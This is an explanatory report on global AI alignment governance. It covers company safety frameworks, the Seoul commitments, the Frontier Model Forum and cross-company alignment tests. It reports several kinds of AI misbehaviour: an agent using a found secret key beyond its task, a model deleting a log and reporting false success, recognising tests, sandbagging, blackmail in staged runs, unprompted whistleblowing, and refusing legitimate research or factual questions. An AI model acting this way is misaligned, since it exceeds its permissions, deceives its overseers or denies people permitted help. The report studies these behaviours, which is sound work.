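# Global governance of AI alignment: why there is no common playbook, and how frontier developers coordinate

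## What a common playbook for alignment would contain

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims that its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching it. Misalignment occurs when a system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. Both terms began in research and became part of governance once a small number of companies started selling systems that operate computers, write software and work for long stretches without supervision. No outside body tells these companies how to test a system for misalignment or how much misalignment is too much.

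The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for its flagship model, gives an example of misalignment. A worker asks an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself) to find out why a program sends duplicate notifications. The agent looks through the settings of a running service, finds a secret key, and uses it without permission to read Slack messages as if it were that service. An agent that only failed to find the cause of the duplicates would be incompetent rather than misaligned. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company, with simulated tools, and an automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replays for behaviour to which a reasonable user would strongly object. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 such flags.

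Misalignment can arise without anyone intending it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. In goal misspecification, developers reward an imperfect proxy for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct without making the answers more accurate. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong goal even though the training was sound. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot, then moved the coin. The agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. Training could not have exposed this error because the coin had always been there.

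The worst feared outcome of misalignment is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Bengio and colleagues report that some find even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will detect the danger in time. Common tests would be useful whoever is right, because everyone would consider the agent with the stolen key a problem.

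### The developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Which companies qualify is a matter of judgement. In late 2026 the American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, and Europe has Mistral AI, based in Paris. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at about 5. Rules that bound only the American companies would therefore cover most of the hardware but leave out several of their strongest competitors.

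### Six parts

A common playbook here means a single set of tests, thresholds, responses, incident reports, outside checks and penalties that every frontier developer follows. Civil aviation and nuclear power have had versions of each for decades.

| Part | What it would settle for alignment | A counterpart in aviation or nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed tests | Which scenarios every developer runs, in what wording, and how to score them | The maker of a large passenger aircraft must show that a full cabin can evacuate in 90 seconds with half the exits blocked |
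| Thresholds | What rate of misaligned behaviour is too high | Designers must show that a catastrophic system failure is rarer than about one in a billion flight hours |
| Required responses | When a developer must retrain a model, restrict it or halt work on it | A reactor shuts down automatically when certain readings leave their permitted range |
| Incident reports | What a developer must disclose after a failure, to whom and how fast | Flight crews report near misses as well as accidents |
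| Outside verification | Who may examine a model and the developer's claims about it, and with what access | The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at operating power plants |
| Consequences for breach | What a developer loses by ignoring the other five | The European Union bars airlines it judges unsafe from its airspace |

AI companies have parts of such a playbook. Bengio and colleagues count twelve that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, meaning a company's own policy linking what a model can do to the safeguards it must have. Miailhe counts nine of twelve leading companies that set thresholds, but finds "no common benchmark", since each company chooses its own. Two developers can therefore both report that a model is below the threshold when they have set different thresholds and measured different things.

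### Why alignment is harder to standardise than capability

Most tests that could go into a playbook today concern dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or answering questions about synthesizing biological agents. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* compares the model in such a test to someone taking an exam. The tester sets hard problems, supplies the tools and counts the successes. One clear success is enough to show that the model has the capability.

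Alignment tests measure what a model tends to do. O'Brien's examples include tests of whether models disable oversight to avoid replacement, conceal information that users would consider important, or give false answers because they are more agreeable. Passing these tests is limited evidence of alignment, because a model that behaves well in a thousand scenarios may behave badly in one the tester didn't think of.

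*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds an alignment test. The team put four models to work as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. Another AI model wrote the user's messages and the replies from the software tools. Each scenario specified the purpose of the research, the method, whether the work threatened to alter or replace the model under test, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. The team found no sabotage, but warned that it might miss a model that sabotages only when highly confident of escaping detection, or one that waits for some other trigger.

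Scoring was also difficult. An automated grader flagged some runs as sabotage, but when people read a sample of those, all were false alarms. Two Anthropic models often refused to help with research that they described as concerning, such as work to reduce a model's autonomy. Whether that counts as misalignment depends on whose intentions define the term. Bengio and colleagues leave this open in their glossary, where the relevant intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. That breadth is acceptable in a textbook definition, but a pass mark has to be more specific, because otherwise one company could record the refusals as a defect and another as good conduct.

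The wording of a test's instructions matters as much as the scoring. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, the institute gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. OpenAI reports that when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, Astra took malicious actions beyond the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, including attacks on open-source software projects. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, the count was 2 of 500. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the model would fail under the first wording and pass under the second. Both wordings are valid, but the first tests whether the model respects unstated limits and the second whether it respects stated ones. In its own test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible, OpenAI reported a rate of 0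 per cent for Astra, against 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so anyone who saw only that test would have concluded that the problem was gone.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use, is a further difficulty with no good parallel in aviation or nuclear power. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the test measures little beyond how the model behaves when tested. Volkswagen engineers produced the same effect in diesel cars by deliberately writing software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted, and European regulators have since added tests on the open road. A language model, however, can acquire this ability in training without anyone intending it.

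Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deception in AI models, measured the effect in Astra. It tested a near-final version in six simulated environments over three days and read the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. At a high reasoning setting, 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples contained remarks about being in a test, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6 per cent. In one environment, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Given the awareness rates and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

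Counting such remarks probably understates how well models can recognise tests, because a model can recognise one without writing about it. O'Brien cites British government testing in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but disclosed any awareness of them in 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent.

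The alternative is to ask models directly whether a conversation is a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, to 12 models and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. A transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test. Each model's result is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families the newest model did best.

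Even this measure depends on how it is designed. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen to suit one model could work badly on another, and that the scores for real conversations depended partly on which company's model had produced those conversations. If left uncorrected, such design choices can produce errors larger than the differences between the models. Definitions also differ. Li and colleagues mean only the ability to tell the two settings apart, whereas Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) also includes adapting behaviour to the setting.

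Some evidence suggests that models' awareness of being tested distorts alignment tests less than the raw rates imply. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models write that they are in a test, it has little effect on their behaviour. In OpenAI's replays of office tasks, excluding every case with a visible sign of awareness still left Astra with about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, though that comparison can't remove awareness that leaves no trace in the text. Better simulation also helps, up to a point. On ordinary coding tasks, the models that Souly and colleagues tested could not reliably tell the institute's simulation from real use; the best was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The sabotage scenarios remained recognisable,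 which may be unavoidable because a high-stakes task that nobody yet gives to models looks suspicious however realistic the surroundings.

So the tests still provide information, but a playbook would need a rule for inconclusive results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model visibly showed awareness of being tested so often that the results were unreliable. In aviation, an aircraft stays uncertified if a test is inconclusive, but there is no common rule for what such a result means for an AI model.

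There is also no common standard for how much access outside evaluators get. The British institute could read the full chain of thought of the Anthropic models in its case study, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. Apollo could read Astra's chain of thought but not GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it compared awareness rates with an older model. Apollo now argues for white-box access, which covers a model's internal workings as well as its outputs.

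All this gives sceptics of early standards a fair argument. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which rules that come too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A good example of a premature rule would be a pass mark set today on a test whose result can change when the questions are reworded. Miailhe proposes starting with vocabulary. The Vienna Convention of 1985 established only common definitions and a forum for comparing data, with no binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. The binding Montreal Protocol followed two years later. The precedent is encouraging, but unlike ozone chemistry, an AI model's behaviour may depend on whether it is being tested.

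### Who has to agree with whom

Coordination between companies is the quickest to arrange because developers can share test methods, examine one another's models and exchange incident reports without waiting for a legislature. But they have little power to punish a developer that stops cooperating, and competition law limits what rivals may agree on.

When companies coordinate with a government, the government can compel them by demanding access, requiring reports and imposing fines. It may also settle for voluntary commitments, which are public promises with no legal penalty for breaking them. Its powers cover only companies that operate or sell in its territory.

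Agreement between governments is the only one of the three kinds that could bind American and Chinese developers to the same terms. It is slow, and it depends on verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping the agreement. The nine cases below include all three.

- July 2023: American companies found the Frontier Model Forum, and two of its members later test each other's models (between companies).
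- November 2023: the Bletchley Park summit begins a series of summits, followed by safety institutes and work at the United Nations (between governments).
- May 2024: developers promise at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks (companies and governments).
- August 2024: the European Union's AI Act enters into force, and American states later pass laws of their own (companies and governments).
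- November 2024: the United States and China agree to keep nuclear-weapons decisions in human hands, and wider talks on AI follow in 2026 (between governments).
- 2026: a plan emerges for an industry standards authority (between companies, with a role for government).
- July 2026: AI agents break into real systems, and companies and governments respond (companies and governments).
- September 2026: heads of leading developers call for a slower pace of development (between companies, with appeals to governments).
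- September 2026: six technology companies sign a White House accord, alongside plans for federal review of new models (companies and a government).

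## The Seoul commitments and the companies' own safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first company safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed within months. On 17 May 2024, Google DeepMind became the third company to adopt one, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the framework's current text. Four days later, around the AI Seoul Summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies, including these three, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the others promised to write frameworks too.

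Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* names most of the signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Meta and xAI also signed. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories. The revision note to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) confirms that more companies had joined by February 2025. Longterm Wiki puts the total at 20, including the chipmaker Nvidia. Two of the newcomers, MiniMax and 01.AI, are Chinese. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI did not sign.

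The signatories agreed to manage severe risks, to be accountable for how they do so, and to be open with outsiders about it. Most importantly, each company sets its own threshold for intolerable risk and explains how it will stay below it. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reports that, in the extreme case, each company promises not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot mitigate. The commitments carry no penalty, and nobody outside the company is responsible for judging whether it has exceeded its own threshold.

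There was already some reason to doubt such promises. At the Bletchley Park summit six months earlier, four developers had agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had still not given the British institute that access in late April 2024.

Companies have done better at publishing their frameworks, which were due at the Paris summit of February 2025. Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Cohere, Naver, G42 and the American start-up Magic have joined the first three companies in doing so. Zhipu had not published one by the end of 2025.

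In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed separate safety commitments drawn up by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a state-backed industry body. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, and be more transparent. Much of this overlaps with the Seoul commitments, but the Chinese ones set no risk thresholds and contain no promise to halt, so a company could keep all of them and still release a model that a Seoul signatory would have to hold back.

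### Where misalignment fits in

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all built their frameworks around dangerous capabilities. Misalignment is a tendency rather than a capability, so it fits this design badly, and the three companies have dealt with the problem in different ways.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a category for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. A model falls into this category if people rely on it heavily, it has wide access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals by itself and to act by subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the model could commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. Anthropic expects the problem to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about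 its own safety.

For each category, Anthropic separates what it will do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. For misaligned systems, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not carry out such sabotage. The argument might rest on limits to what the models can access, on monitoring, or on evidence that they lack the tendency to deceive. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. It does plan to describe its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months.

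OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three capabilities: biology and chemistry, hacking, and the ability of AI to improve AI. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI places deception outside these tracked capabilities, among its "research categories", which cover risks that it cannot yet measure rigorously or that do harm mainly by weakening other safeguards. These include sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than in real use, and undermining safeguards, for instance when a model colludes with the AI system meant to monitor it. Findings in these categories matter most once the model has also reached High or Critical in a tracked capability.

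OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian law and with the European Union's code of practice, which requires such a framework. This document does have tiers for loss of control. A model reaches the second of three tiers if it performs like a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when someone monitors its chain of thought. OpenAI calls most of this scale exploratory.

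Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches it when it can understand its surroundings and get around basic oversight well enough that Google can no longer rule out the model significantly undermining human control. This is a "tracked" level, which calls for lighter measures than the "critical" levels Google reserves for severe harm.

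| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of misalignment | A category of its own, for high-stakes settings | Research categories, with exploratory loss-of-control tiers in the legal framework | A tracked level for stealth and situational awareness |
| What triggers action | Heavy reliance, wide access and enough subterfuge to make catastrophic sabotage plausible | Mainly High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or self-improvement | Enough stealth that Google cannot rule out serious loss of human control |
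| What follows | A published risk analysis; a duty to delay only under certain competitive conditions | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Periodic risk assessments, and safeguards before release or high-risk internal use; training may continue |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | "The appropriate governance function", which Google does not identify |
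| Who checks | Outside reviewers in some cases, plus a roughly annual outside audit of procedure | Outside testers, if OpenAI sees a need and they are available | Outside experts, where Google considers it appropriate |

Anthropic must get an outside review in two situations. The first is when a report covers models that have crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake that helps choose Anthropic's board, requests a review. Google aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated danger to the public.

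None of the three companies sets a maximum rate of deception. xAI's framework of August 2025 did. It allowed release only if a model lied in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure. Outsiders can check that figure, but the limit is lenient. Meta's framework of February 2025 provided for stopping development at its critical threshold but covered only hacking and chemical and biological weapons, so misalignment on its own would not have triggered any action. The closest Chinese text is a framework published in July 2025 by the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains its own models, and the consultancy Concordia AI. It covers loss of control and sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable risk.

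### One deceptive model under three frameworks

Suppose a developer has nearly finished training a model and already uses it widely for its own research. The model fails exercises on a hacking test but solves the same exercises when they come up as ordinary work. In a simulated office task, it makes a mistake, deletes the log entry that would have exposed it, and reports success. It is an excellent programmer but cannot replace the company's researchers.

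OpenAI would first have to discard the model's hacking score. Staff would then have to find a test that gets around the deliberate failures or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's real ability. If that limit were High, OpenAI would need safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use, and those safeguards would have to withstand the kind of deception it had found. If the limit were Critical, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified good enough safeguards. But if the model stayed below High on everything, the deleted log entry would not trigger any further requirements under the Preparedness Framework. The loss-of-control tiers might not help either, because the second tier requires reliable evasion and this model has been caught twice.

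Google's staff would ask how stealthy the model is. Since they caught it, they could reasonably conclude that it cannot yet get around basic oversight. If it had reached no other threshold, the risk would be acceptable under the framework. If they decided that it had reached the stealth threshold, they would have to show either that safeguards had reduced the risk enough or that the model was very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies before approving it. The deleted log entry makes the second argument very hard to sustain. Google would probably have to add something like chain-of-thought monitoring before releasing the model or letting it automate AI research, though training could continue in the meantime.

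Anthropic would probably place the model in its high-stakes category, given the wide internal use and the evidence of subterfuge. If it judged the risk to be significantly greater than any it had publicly analysed before, it would have 30 days to publish an analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether the case for safety was adequate. They could delay the model, and the policy commits Anthropic to "strongly consider" a pause if that would benefit safety. But they would not be required to delay it, because that requirement applies only to models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

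So for the same model, OpenAI could halt training, Google could continue it under closer watch, and Anthropic could publish a risk analysis. Small changes to the example would change how the three frameworks rank in strictness. If the model were a weak hacker but very good at hiding its tracks, Google's framework would probably require more than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The deleted log entry alone would not force a halt at any of the three companies.

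OpenAI had to apply its Critical clause to a real model in August 2026, though over hacking ability rather than deception. It announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response to this and to its agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Many other Astra workloads would stay paused until they met new security standards, but some Astra training already met them and continued.

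Whether this was the halt that the framework requires is debatable. The clause applies only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides what is adequate. The company went further than its framework on alignment. It now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and staff are now expected to pause an activity if monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework itself is due for revision.

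### How the promise to pause weakened

Anthropic once made the plainest promise of the three. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and this commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

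Under version 3.0 of its safety framework, dated 24 February 2026, Anthropic now has a duty to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines these as models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whose contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must match those competitors' precautions, and delay until it does. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard at a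 reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

Anthropic calls this a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful set the pace and the careful one loses the ability to do safety research on the best models. The company acknowledges that this has not happened yet. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI, describes a second justification. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

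By early 2026, that second problem had arisen in practice. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old policy's threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that the judgement was getting harder and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. To its credit, Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, but an outsider had no good way to tell whether the threshold judgement was right.

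Critics mostly object that Anthropic broke a promise. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change by Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, argues that the old policy was plainly unconditional, because Anthropic could have written that it would pause only if others did. The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the abandoned commitments include one not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He reports Karnofsky's view that specific commitments were a mistake from the start and that aspirational goals work better. He adds that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments.

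Some of this criticism underrates the case for a conditional promise. A company that offers to pause if its rivals do gives them a reason to pause, which an unconditional promise does not. But the offer works only if each company can see what the others are doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions apply. Three companies that measure misalignment in different ways cannot easily supply "strong evidence" about one another. Common tests would help, and so might the standards authority that the industry is planning. Without such measures, the conditions may never be met. A clarification of April 2026 states that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, a freedom that every company already has.

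The rewrite added a requirement that Anthropic acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks they add little to the risks from other companies' models. The board and the trust must also now both approve the Risk Report if a comparison with those models plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

OpenAI's clause on rivals is narrower and dates from April 2025. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that capability. It reasons that overall risk will already have risen and that its own safeguards can then do less to reduce it. Before lowering them, it must rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Even with that last condition,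 the clause would let standards fall gradually towards those of the least careful company.

The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, found the 2025 text clearly better than the previous version but "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". Its main complaint is that OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that a safeguard works, which leaves little basis for holding the company to account.

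Google never made a promise as strong as Anthropic's. Google DeepMind writes that some of its precautions will protect society only if all relevant organisations take similar ones. When it assesses misuse risk, weak safeguards on a comparable public model count in favour of release, because Google's model would then add little danger. Its misalignment criteria do not include that argument, although Google may still judge the security around a model by what other companies do. The distinction makes sense because a terrorist refused by one chatbot can turn to another, whereas a competitor having a misaligned model does not make one inside Google any safer.

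### Outside grades

Companies have mostly checked their own compliance. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year and reported several lapses, including a round of tests finished three days late and some tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The report was candid, but the same company had found the lapses, judged their seriousness and changed the rule.

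The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes the best-known outside assessment, the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Zhipu, Meta and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba a D−. In existential safety, the area that includes plans for keeping control of systems smarter than people, no company scored above a D.

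The ranking probably reflects companies' openness more than how well aligned their models are. Experts who work from published material can give little credit for undisclosed precautions, which may hurt the Chinese developers in particular. The institute also has its own political position, although it leaves the grading to the panel. The experts graded Anthropic while its unconditional promise to pause was still in force, so its C+ applies to a policy that the company has since replaced.

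## The Frontier Model Forum and tests of one company's models by another

The experts who grade developers for the AI Safety Index work from published documents and questionnaires, but the developers know far more about where alignment goes wrong. Since 2023 the largest American developers have had an organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, for sharing some of that knowledge. In 2025 two of them also tested each other's models for misalignment.

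### What the Forum does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by its members, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Chinese frontier developers do not belong to the Forum. Among the other major developers, only xAI was outside it in July 2026, according to the South African news site TechCentral.

The founders planned to work on alignment, and their announcement listed research on scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check unaided) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), along with a public library of tests and benchmarks. The Forum has since concentrated on misuse. Its statement of purpose, *Our mission*, gives priority to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and to advanced hacking. Its five workstreams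 cover biology, hacking, nuclear risk, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks, and none is specifically on alignment. The frameworks group comes closest. The Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* lists standard evaluation protocols and reporting requirements among the group's aims, and these could one day cover misalignment.

In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. Their experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out its scope, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information that members can share. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) or poisoned training data. The second is threats from people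 who try to steal or manipulate a model. The third is evidence of capabilities that might cause large-scale harm, including weapons development, hacking and autonomy.

The agent in OpenAI's Astra system card that took a secret key and read Slack messages has no obvious place in this list. Nobody had attacked or jailbroken it, and the ability to use a key it found is hardly a threat to society. The nearest entry is "model autonomy", but that refers to a model's capabilities, and the problem here was how the agent behaved.

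Sharing is also voluntary, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 confirms. The Forum cannot order a test, set a threshold or hold up a release. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* notes that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. The membership criteria are light. The Forum asks a company for evidence that it reviews its models' safety, that a review may delay or suspend a release, and that it supports outside research. Members must also attend workshops and help fund the Forum for at least three years.

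In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer legal frameworks and protections for companies that share information. Competition law is one reason rivals are cautious about sharing, but commercial interest probably matters as much. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies use the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor collects a model's answers and uses them to build its own model. Copying harms every member, and a company risks little by warning the others about it. A company has less reason to report that its own model deceived its staff, because rivals could use the report to win customers.

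The Forum's most concrete attempt at a common measure is a draft scale for jailbreaks, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. It gives a jailbreak from zero to three points on each of four criteria: how much hacking ability it adds beyond what existing tools offer, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The first criterion matters most. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic may score zero on it, because criminals already sell that service. The draft is open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

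A similar scale would also be useful for misaligned behaviour, since developers have no shared way to compare the severity of incidents. It would need a different basis, because the jailbreak scale measures what an attacker gains over the alternatives, and there is no attacker when a model deletes a log entry on its own initiative.

### The exchange of summer 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's released models, and both published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025). Both companies ran the same tests on their own models for comparison. They used each other's developer APIs, and each relaxed some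 of the filters around its models so that the other could test the models' own behaviour.

Anthropic tested the models for cooperation with harmful requests, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), unprompted whistleblowing, self-preservation, and the ability to sabotage work without detection. Most of its results came from an automated auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 that does not refuse harmful requests. Starting from 250 short prompts, the auditor invented situations and played the user in them. Another Claude model then scored the transcripts, usually without being told which model was being tested. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

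OpenAI tested whether the Claude models would follow their operator's instructions when a user pushed against those instructions, resist jailbreaks, avoid inventing facts, and refrain from scheming. OpenAI designed the scheming tests with Apollo Research, and they put a model under pressure in 13 simulated tasks. In one, an agent must promise a supervisor not to use a powerful tool, then finds that breaking the promise would give a much better result. In another, the agent faces an impossible programming job and can either admit that the job can't be done or claim to have finished.

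| What the tester looked for | Tester | Main result | Limit on comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily than o3 or the Claude models | Scores depend on which situations the auditor tried |
| Needless refusals | Anthropic | o3 in about 4% of conversations, Sonnet 4 in under 1% | The situations were extreme |
| Blackmail in a staged scenario | Anthropic | o3 in 9% of runs, o4-mini in 1% | Anthropic had to alter the scenario for these two models |
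| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores | Too easy to separate the best models |
| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | The Claude models refused as many as 70%; o3 and o4-mini answered more and invented more | A refusal avoids an error but leaves the user without an answer |
| Scheming, 100 runs of each task | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates, with almost no difference between the companies | OpenAI developed most tasks against its own smaller models |

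Bowman and colleagues found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned", but they found concerning behavior in all of them. When their instructions encouraged compliance, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with planning attacks and making drugs, often after a simple request. Every model but o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, and even o3 went along with a simulated cancer patient's increasingly far-fetched belief that an oncologist was poisoning them.

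The whistleblowing cases are harder to judge. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 ran a city's water supply during a drought and learned that luxury hotels were getting over 200 times as much water per person as the slums. When executives tried to reverse its changes, it emailed reporters. The auditor had stressed the model's autonomy and placed a list of press contacts where the model would find it, but did not tell it to use them. Some readers would approve of what GPT-4.1 did, but Bowman and colleagues call such behaviour concerning because a model could misread the evidence, or someone could deliberately feed it false evidence.

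### Why there is no league table

The results are not a sound basis for ranking the six models. Each company ran the same tests on all six in its half of the exercise, but the conditions were far from equal, and neither company claimed to offer an exact comparison.

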